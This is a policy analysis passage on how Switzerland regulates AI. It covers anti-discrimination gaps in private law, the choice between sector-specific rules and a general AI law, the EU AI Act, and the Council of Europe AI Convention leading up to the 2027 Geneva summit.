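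A newer proposal would give the applicant more information. The Federal Commission for Women's Issues (EKF) and the Federal Commission against Racism (EKR), which had commissioned the legal opinion, published recommendations under the same title. EKF and EKR (2025) propose extending the duty to inform and the right to learn the logic behind a decision to decisions that are substantially, though not fully, automated. They argue that the risk of discrimination does not depend on the degree of automation. The applicant would then learn that a model had scored her and how it worked, but the proposal would not give a consumer group the right to ask.

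### When the discriminator is a company

Even if the applicant could show that the model disadvantaged people of her origin, she might not win in court. Swiss law mostly forbids discrimination only by the state, with narrow exceptions for private parties. The Gender Equality Act binds private employers, whether they use hiring software or a human recruiter, but it does not cover loans. Under the Act, an employee only has to make discrimination plausible, and the employer must then rebut it. The Disability Equality Act covers private companies that offer services to the public, but only for particularly crass unequal treatment. EKF and EKR see an especially large gap in private law's protection against racial discrimination.

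At a conference in Bern on 18 November 2025 (commissions' press release, *Diskriminierende Algorithmen*, 2025), the president of the Commission against Racism, Ursula Schneider Schüttel, said that some car insurers calculate premiums with AI models and that young men without a typically Swiss surname end up paying more, according to Swissinfo's *AI-driven discrimination*. Swissinfo mentions similar reports in Swiss media but gives no figures and names no insurer, so the example illustrates how such discrimination could work but is weak evidence of how common it is.

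Someone could test this fairly easily by requesting quotes for two drivers who differ only in their surnames. If the premiums differed, the insurer might reply that its model reflects past claims. Under the constitution, the state would have to show that such unequal treatment served a legitimate aim and was suitable, necessary and reasonable. A private insurer has no general duty to do so.

Recommendation 2 only asked the legislature to examine whether the rules on discrimination needed changing. A year and a half later, the 2021 position paper proposed a general equal treatment law that would bind private parties, especially companies. It gave lending and the selection of job applicants as examples. A person would need to present initial evidence of discrimination, and the company would then have to prove that its decision did not rest on a protected characteristic.

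Markus Christen, Abraham Bernstein, Braun Binder and Thouvenin signed both the 2020 study and the position paper. The workshop that produced the paper also included three federal officials who represented Switzerland on the Council of Europe committee studying a legal framework for AI. Some of the study's authors therefore had direct access to people who were shaping policy. This contact could plausibly have influenced the officials, but it does not show that they adopted anything from the study.

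In its position paper, the Digital Society Initiative wanted people to recognise when they are dealing with an algorithm and to understand decisions that affect them. It proposed a register of the state's systems for the interested public and called for more openness about how social media select content. It did not repeat the recommendation that outsiders have a general right to question private users of AI, although four of the people who had backed this transparency on demand signed the paper.

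Support for a wider ban on discrimination has grown. In September 2024, AlgorithmWatch's Swiss organisation appealed to the Federal Council to make protection against discrimination a priority in regulating AI. Forty-five organisations backed the appeal, as did more than seventy figures from research and business and members of parliament from six parties. AlgorithmWatch wants compulsory impact assessments, a lighter burden of proof, collective legal remedies and an extension of the ban to private parties. EKF and EKR also call for a general law against discrimination, which would let specialised organisations sue and, as a rule, make proceedings free for victims.

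The commissions also propose adding a principle to the Data Protection Act that nobody may suffer discrimination through the processing of their personal data, though this fits awkwardly with Recommendation 2. They argue that the principle would be relatively easy to introduce and that the Federal Data Protection and Information Commissioner could enforce it on his own initiative. It would address the study's objection that data protection law ignores consequences, but not the other objection, that the Act does not cover systems that use no personal data. The principle would be useful as an addition to a general equal treatment law, which is how the commissions present it, but a poor substitute for one.

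Interior Minister Elisabeth Baume-Schneider told Swissinfo that she took the legal opinion seriously and that the government was working on a legal framework to close the gaps, alongside its preparations for the AI Convention. Parliament may be harder to persuade. *Aktionsplan zur Verbesserung des Diskriminierungsschutzes*, an entry in the political chronicle Année Politique Suisse, records two attempts to improve protection against discrimination in general. Both followed a 2016 report that found gaps in private law, especially for LGBTIQ+ people. In 2017 the National Council rejected a motion from its own legal affairs committee by the casting vote of its president, Jürg Stahl of the right-wing Swiss People's Party (SVP). It later rejected a motion by Min Li Marti for an action plan by a clearer margin.

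Neither motion was about AI, but a general equal treatment law would revive the same dispute. Marti, a Social Democrat, and Franz Grüter of the SVP co-chair Parldigi, the parliamentary group on digital sustainability. When Senn (2024) interviewed them for *Wo steht die Schweizer Politik im Bereich KI?*, they described how they find majorities across party lines on digital policy but disagreed about AI and discrimination.

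## One AI law or many amendments, and the Council of Europe convention

Christen and colleagues opposed a general law on AI. In Recommendation 1, they proposed that lawmakers instead amend the law of each field in which AI causes problems. The Federal Council has mostly followed this approach, but in February 2025 it also decided to ratify the Council of Europe's AI Convention, which will require some rules that apply to all fields.

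### The argument for going field by field

The researchers reached their advice in four steps:

1. AI is a basic technology with extremely varied uses, and its future uses are hard to predict.
2. The risk of a use depends on who uses the system, for what purpose, with which data and under which existing laws. It also depends on the AI technique.
3. AI therefore raises different legal questions, which no uniform rule can answer.
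4. A general AI law would not serve its purpose, so lawmakers should look for concrete problems in each field and regulate them where this makes sense.

They wanted the government to repeat this review regularly as part of its Digital Switzerland Strategy and to watch the EU as it did so. Ursula von der Leyen, the new president of the European Commission, had promised to propose legislation on AI within the Commission's first 100 days in office.

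The risk of an AI system depends on how it is used. Face recognition software can sort holiday photos or pick a suspect out of a crowd. A general law is still possible, because it does not have to impose the same duties on everyone.

Recommendation 1 also combines technology neutrality with a sector-specific approach, though a law can have either without the other. A law is technology-neutral if it applies whatever tools people use, and sector-specific if it covers a single field. The general equal treatment law that some of the researchers later proposed would be technology-neutral but would cover every field. A clause on AI in the law on medical devices would be sector-specific but not technology-neutral. The argument from context supports sector-specific law, but it gives no particular reason to avoid mentioning AI.

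Recommendation 4 has neither property, because it would require all private users to disclose their use of AI in decisions that significantly affect people. The researchers evidently accepted that some rules on AI must be general, so Recommendation 1 is best read as opposing a single comprehensive statute.

### The EU's graded law

The EU has since passed such a statute. Its AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024 and sets duties according to the danger a system poses to health, safety or fundamental rights. OFCOM's *Auslegeordnung zur Regulierung von künstlicher Intelligenz* (2025), an overview of ways to regulate AI in Switzerland, describes four levels:

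- **Unacceptable risk:** the EU bans these systems, with exceptions. Scoring people by their social behaviour is one example.
- **High risk:** providers must assess the risks, use data of high quality and document the system in detail before they put it on the market.
- **Limited risk:** transparency duties apply.
- **Minimal or no risk:** there are no duties, though companies may adopt voluntary codes.

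The Act classes a German bank's model for rating borrowers as high-risk but imposes no duties for the bank's spam filter. Like the Swiss researchers, the EU started from the observation that risk depends on use, and it built this into one law. A general law can therefore deal with different risks, although this does not show that Switzerland needs one.

Recommendation 1 is harder to apply to general-purpose models, which the AI Act treats separately. These models can write text, process images or translate, and other companies build products on them, so lawmakers have no single context to examine. If Switzerland regulated AI only by field, the duties would fall on the hospital or bank that uses a model, and neither can easily find out how the developer trained it.

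There are still good reasons for Switzerland not to copy the Act. The Federal Office of Justice concluded, in the legal analysis that OFCOM published with its overview, that moving towards the EU's rules would take extensive legislation. The Act is also mainly a product safety law and gives individuals few rights, so adopting it would give only limited help to someone who had been refused a loan.

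Swiss companies already have to follow the Act if they sell AI systems in the EU or if people there use what their systems produce. Copying the Act into Swiss law would extend these duties to companies that serve only the domestic market. But OFCOM noted that similar rules could make it easier to sell Swiss products with AI components in the EU. The effect depends largely on the agreement under which Switzerland and the EU recognise each other's product assessments. A second approval procedure may cost an exporter more than a stricter Swiss law would.

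### Problems that every field shares

Critics of sector-specific regulation worry that some problems will not be covered by any sector's rules. OFCOM's sector analysis supports them to some extent. It found that different fields generally face similar difficulties with AI, namely decisions that people cannot trace, data protection and discrimination, although their importance varies by field. If health, transport and energy all need a transparency rule, writing it separately for each takes more work and may produce three different rules, while a field that nobody reviews will have no rule at all.

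Defenders can reply that a gap between sector laws is not a legal vacuum, since Swiss law applies to AI in full, according to the Federal Office of Justice's analysis. But the same analysis found that AI called for some changes to the law regardless of the convention. One example is private law's weak protection against discrimination, which no single sector's law would fix.

The study proposes regular reviews to find gaps. Such reviews work only if an office is responsible for looking across all the fields. If the government had simply continued with sector-specific regulation, OFCOM expected no coordinated federal approach to shared problems beyond the usual consultation between offices.

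A third reply is that shared problems may still need different solutions. A doctor who relies on diagnostic software needs a different explanation from a customer who sees a personalised price. This is a good argument for leaving details to each field, but it does not weaken the case for a general principle that people should be able to understand decisions that affect them.

OFCOM compared twenty countries in 2024 and found no clear trend towards either general or sector-specific AI rules. Britain and Israel preferred sector-specific rules because they thought these better suited a fast-moving technology, while the EU, Canada, Brazil and South Korea had chosen or were preparing general ones. However, many countries were moving towards assessing the risks of AI in the same way across sectors.

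### From Strasbourg to the decision of February 2025

Switzerland helped write international AI rules well before it had decided on its own. In April 2022 the Federal Council issued a report on international AI rules, a subject the 2019 working group had assigned to the foreign ministry. In September it approved a mandate for negotiations on a Council of Europe convention. Thomas Schneider, an ambassador and deputy director of OFCOM, chaired the negotiating committee.

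Fifty-seven countries took part, including all G7 members. The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers adopted the text on 17 May 2024. When it opened for signature that September, the EU, Britain and the United States were among the first to sign.

Meanwhile, on 22 November 2023, the Federal Council had ordered an overview of regulatory options by the end of 2024. It left the result open but wanted options that built on existing Swiss law and were compatible with both the AI Act and the convention. About 25 federal offices worked on the overview, and OFCOM also heard from business, researchers, civil society and the cantons. They set out three courses, each going further than the one before:

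- **Continue as before:** regulate by topic and sector, with no new general rules on AI.
- **Ratify the AI Convention:** either with a minimal implementation, in which the state has wider duties than companies, or with a fuller one, in which their duties are similar.
- **Ratify and follow the EU:** implement the convention with a law modelled on the AI Act.

On 12 February 2025 the Federal Council decided to ratify the convention without copying the AI Act. It wants legal amendments to be as sector-specific as possible, with general rules only in central areas that affect fundamental rights, such as data protection. Work on rules for particular sectors, including healthcare and transport, is also continuing, according to the Swiss government's notice *AI regulation* (2025). Federal Councillor Albert Rösti signed the convention in Strasbourg on 27 March 2025 (Burkhalter 2026, *Rechtliche Aspekte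 von KI*).

The decision only partly follows Recommendation 1. The Federal Council rejected "continue as before", which was the closest of the three options to the study's advice. It kept the preference for sector-specific law but accepted that some problems need general rules. Its example of a general rule, data protection, also fits poorly with Recommendation 2, which warned lawmakers not to treat AI as a data protection problem.

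OFCOM's overview does not mention TA-SWISS in its history of Swiss AI policy, where one would most expect the study to be credited. The history goes from the working group's 2019 report to the 2020 guidelines and the 2022 competence network. OFCOM was willing to name outside voices, since it cites AlgorithmWatch's appeal on discrimination and a postulate by Marcel Dobler, a National Council member for the liberal FDP, to show that calls for legal clarity were growing. The postulate asked the government to resolve uncertainty about the law on AI and to promote innovation. Because the overview does not credit the study in this way, the preference for sector-specific amendments found in both counts as convergence.

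### What the convention asks of Switzerland

States that ratify the convention must ensure that AI systems are consistent with human rights, democratic processes and the rule of law throughout their life. They must also follow principles such as transparency, accountability, equality and data protection, give people legal remedies, and provide for risk assessment and supervision. Their measures should reflect how severe and how likely a harm would be.

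States have wide discretion in how they do this. The convention does not ban any particular use of AI, though governments must consider whether they need bans or moratoria. It does not cover defence, lets states decide whether to apply it to national security, and largely exempts research and development.

The convention applies directly to public bodies. For companies, a state must address the risks in a way that serves the convention's purpose and declare which measures it will use. OFCOM thought self-regulation would probably not be enough without state action. In its reply to a parliamentary question in 2025, reproduced in datenrecht.ch's *Take-Aways (AI)*, the Federal Council confirmed that the rules would mainly affect state bodies but would also make private ones accountable where fundamental rights might be at stake.

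It is uncertain how far the convention will apply between private parties. OFCOM expects it to apply only where fundamental rights already have some effect between them. That effect can be direct, as with the constitutional right to equal pay for women and men, or indirect, through a rule of private law. Because private law has gaps in its protection against discrimination, the convention may give the refused loan applicant little more protection unless parliament goes beyond the minimum.

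The table compares the convention's main duties with the study's advice and with OFCOM's assessment of Swiss law.

| Duty under the AI Convention | Nearest advice in the 2020 study | Existing Swiss law |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency and oversight (Article 8) | Disclose the use of AI (3, 4); transparency on demand for outsiders (4) | Does not go far enough |
| Equality and non-discrimination | Examine whether the rules on discrimination need changing (2) | Would work better with more transparency |
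| Remedies and procedural safeguards (Articles 14 and 15) | Enable people to judge whether the state acted lawfully, and to appeal (3) | Does not go far enough |
| Assessment of risks and effects (Article 16) | Criteria for telling risky official uses from harmless ones (V-1) | Covers only single aspects, such as data protection |
| Public consultation on important AI questions (Article 19) | Public dialogue on opportunities and risks (7) | Sufficient |
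| Effective supervision (Article 26) | No general supervisor; labour inspectorates for monitoring at work (A-2) | New legal basis needed |

The convention is most similar to the study in that it places more demands on the state than on companies. The study based this on the state's power over citizens, while the convention follows human rights treaties, which have traditionally bound primarily states. The convention gives consumer groups no general right to question a company, so Switzerland could ratify it without introducing transparency on demand. It goes further than the study on supervision.

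### The bill and the voluntary measures

The Federal Chancellery had announced a bill for consultation by the end of 2026, but OFCOM reported on 28 October 2026 that the government now plans the consultation for spring 2027. The Federal Office of Justice is leading the drafting of the bill, which is to contain rules on transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment.

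All five subjects concern every field, so the bill may resemble a general AI law more than the phrase "as sector-specific as possible" suggests. In 2025, OFCOM left open whether the new rules would go into existing laws or a new one, and thought several laws would probably need amending. The difference matters less than the dispute over an "AI law" implies, because a package of amendments with one supervisor and one definition of AI would work much like a single statute.

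Switzerland wants to present its sectoral approach at the 2027 AI summit in Geneva, according to *Genf als Bühne*, an interview with Schneider by the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW). The interview's English version describes the Swiss approach as general amendments where necessary and sectoral solutions wherever possible, focusing first on the public sector. The government plans targeted measures for private companies, for example on transparency.

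The second part of the plan consists of measures that are not legally binding, such as industry standards, guidelines and voluntary commitments. OFCOM published two results on 28 October 2026. One is a report on existing and planned measures in sectors such as transport, energy, health and the media, based on a survey of all federal agencies. It is the closest the government has come to the field-by-field review in Recommendation 1. However, that review was meant to be repeated regularly, and an agency that lists its own measures may not notice the problems it has missed.

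The other result is a guide for associations and companies that want to write a code of conduct for AI. It contains blocks of text at three levels of detail and a suggested procedure for agreeing on a code. This approach is quick and cheap, and a small association without lawyers may find it useful. But a voluntary code needs outside checks as much as the private certificates in Recommendation 5 do.

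The government's advisory board on digital policy discussed such measures in February 2026. Participants from politics, business, research and civil society broadly welcomed the combination of law and voluntary measures, according to the Swiss government's press release *Digital Switzerland Advisory Board* (2026). They reasoned that legislation usually takes several years, while voluntary measures can start sooner. The delay to the bill strengthens this argument, but it also leaves companies with only voluntary commitments for longer.

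### Lean rules or stronger ones

Rösti, who heads the department responsible for communications, has argued for restraint. At the advisory board's meeting, he called transparency and traceability essential for public trust and wanted everyone to have room to innovate, though not at the expense of fundamental rights. In Geneva in July 2026, he supported international AI regulation with as lean a framework as possible, according to the news report *Schweiz setzt auf minimale internationale KI-Regulierung* (2026).

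The business federation economiesuisse takes a similar view. *Gute Nachricht aus dem Bundesrat*, its response to the decision of February 2025, welcomed the plan to build on existing law and change it only selectively. The federation wants rules based on principles, which it expects to last longer. It also praised industry agreements and quoted the finding in OFCOM's overview that Switzerland's technology-neutral law provides a stable foundation in principle. The quotation is fair but selective, since OFCOM also found that Switzerland has no general framework for assessing AI risks and lacks the supervision that the convention requires.

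Angela Müller, who heads AlgorithmWatch CH, is among those pressing for stronger rules, such as the compulsory impact assessments her organisation has proposed. Both sides can accept the convention, but they disagree about what companies should have to do. Voluntary measures work best where a company has a reputation to protect and customers can see what it does. A lender whose model disadvantages applicants from certain districts may not face this pressure, because the applicants do not know about the model. The case for binding rules is stronger for decisions of this kind.

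Parliament is preparing for the consultation too. Inside IT's *Parlamentarische Gruppe KI formiert sich* (2026) reported that nearly 30 of its 246 members formed a parliamentary group on AI in autumn 2026, chaired by Dominik Blunschy of the Centre party. Blunschy wants good conditions for innovation and clear limits where necessary. The group plans to meet specialists and visit companies to bring practical knowledge of AI into parliament. Its sponsors are the software company Salesforce and SwissAI, an association of AI users, so members who want a balanced picture will also need to hear from people affected by AI systems' decisions.

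### Severe risks and the Geneva summit

Some members of parliament are more concerned about the most capable AI models than about AI used for loans or benefits. In October 2026, National Council members from all parliamentary groups called on the government to put global AI risks at the centre of the Geneva summit, as Schurter (2026) reported in *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung*. They wanted Switzerland to take the lead and work towards minimum standards for these models.

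Linda de Ventura, a Social Democrat, had gone further during the autumn session. Her motion, with 14 co-signatories, would require the Federal Council to use the summit in June 2027 to launch negotiations on a binding international agreement, as ambitious as possible, to control severe risks from especially powerful AI. The Federal Council opposed the motion in November while sharing part of its aim, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026), but Parliament can still pass it.

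Recommendation 1 offers little help with this proposal. The study set superintelligence aside and examines each use of AI in its own setting, whereas the motion deals with dangers that may come from what a model can do, whoever uses it. The AI Convention would not cover these dangers adequately either, since it largely exempts research and development, which is when governments would have to act to control a dangerous model before its release.
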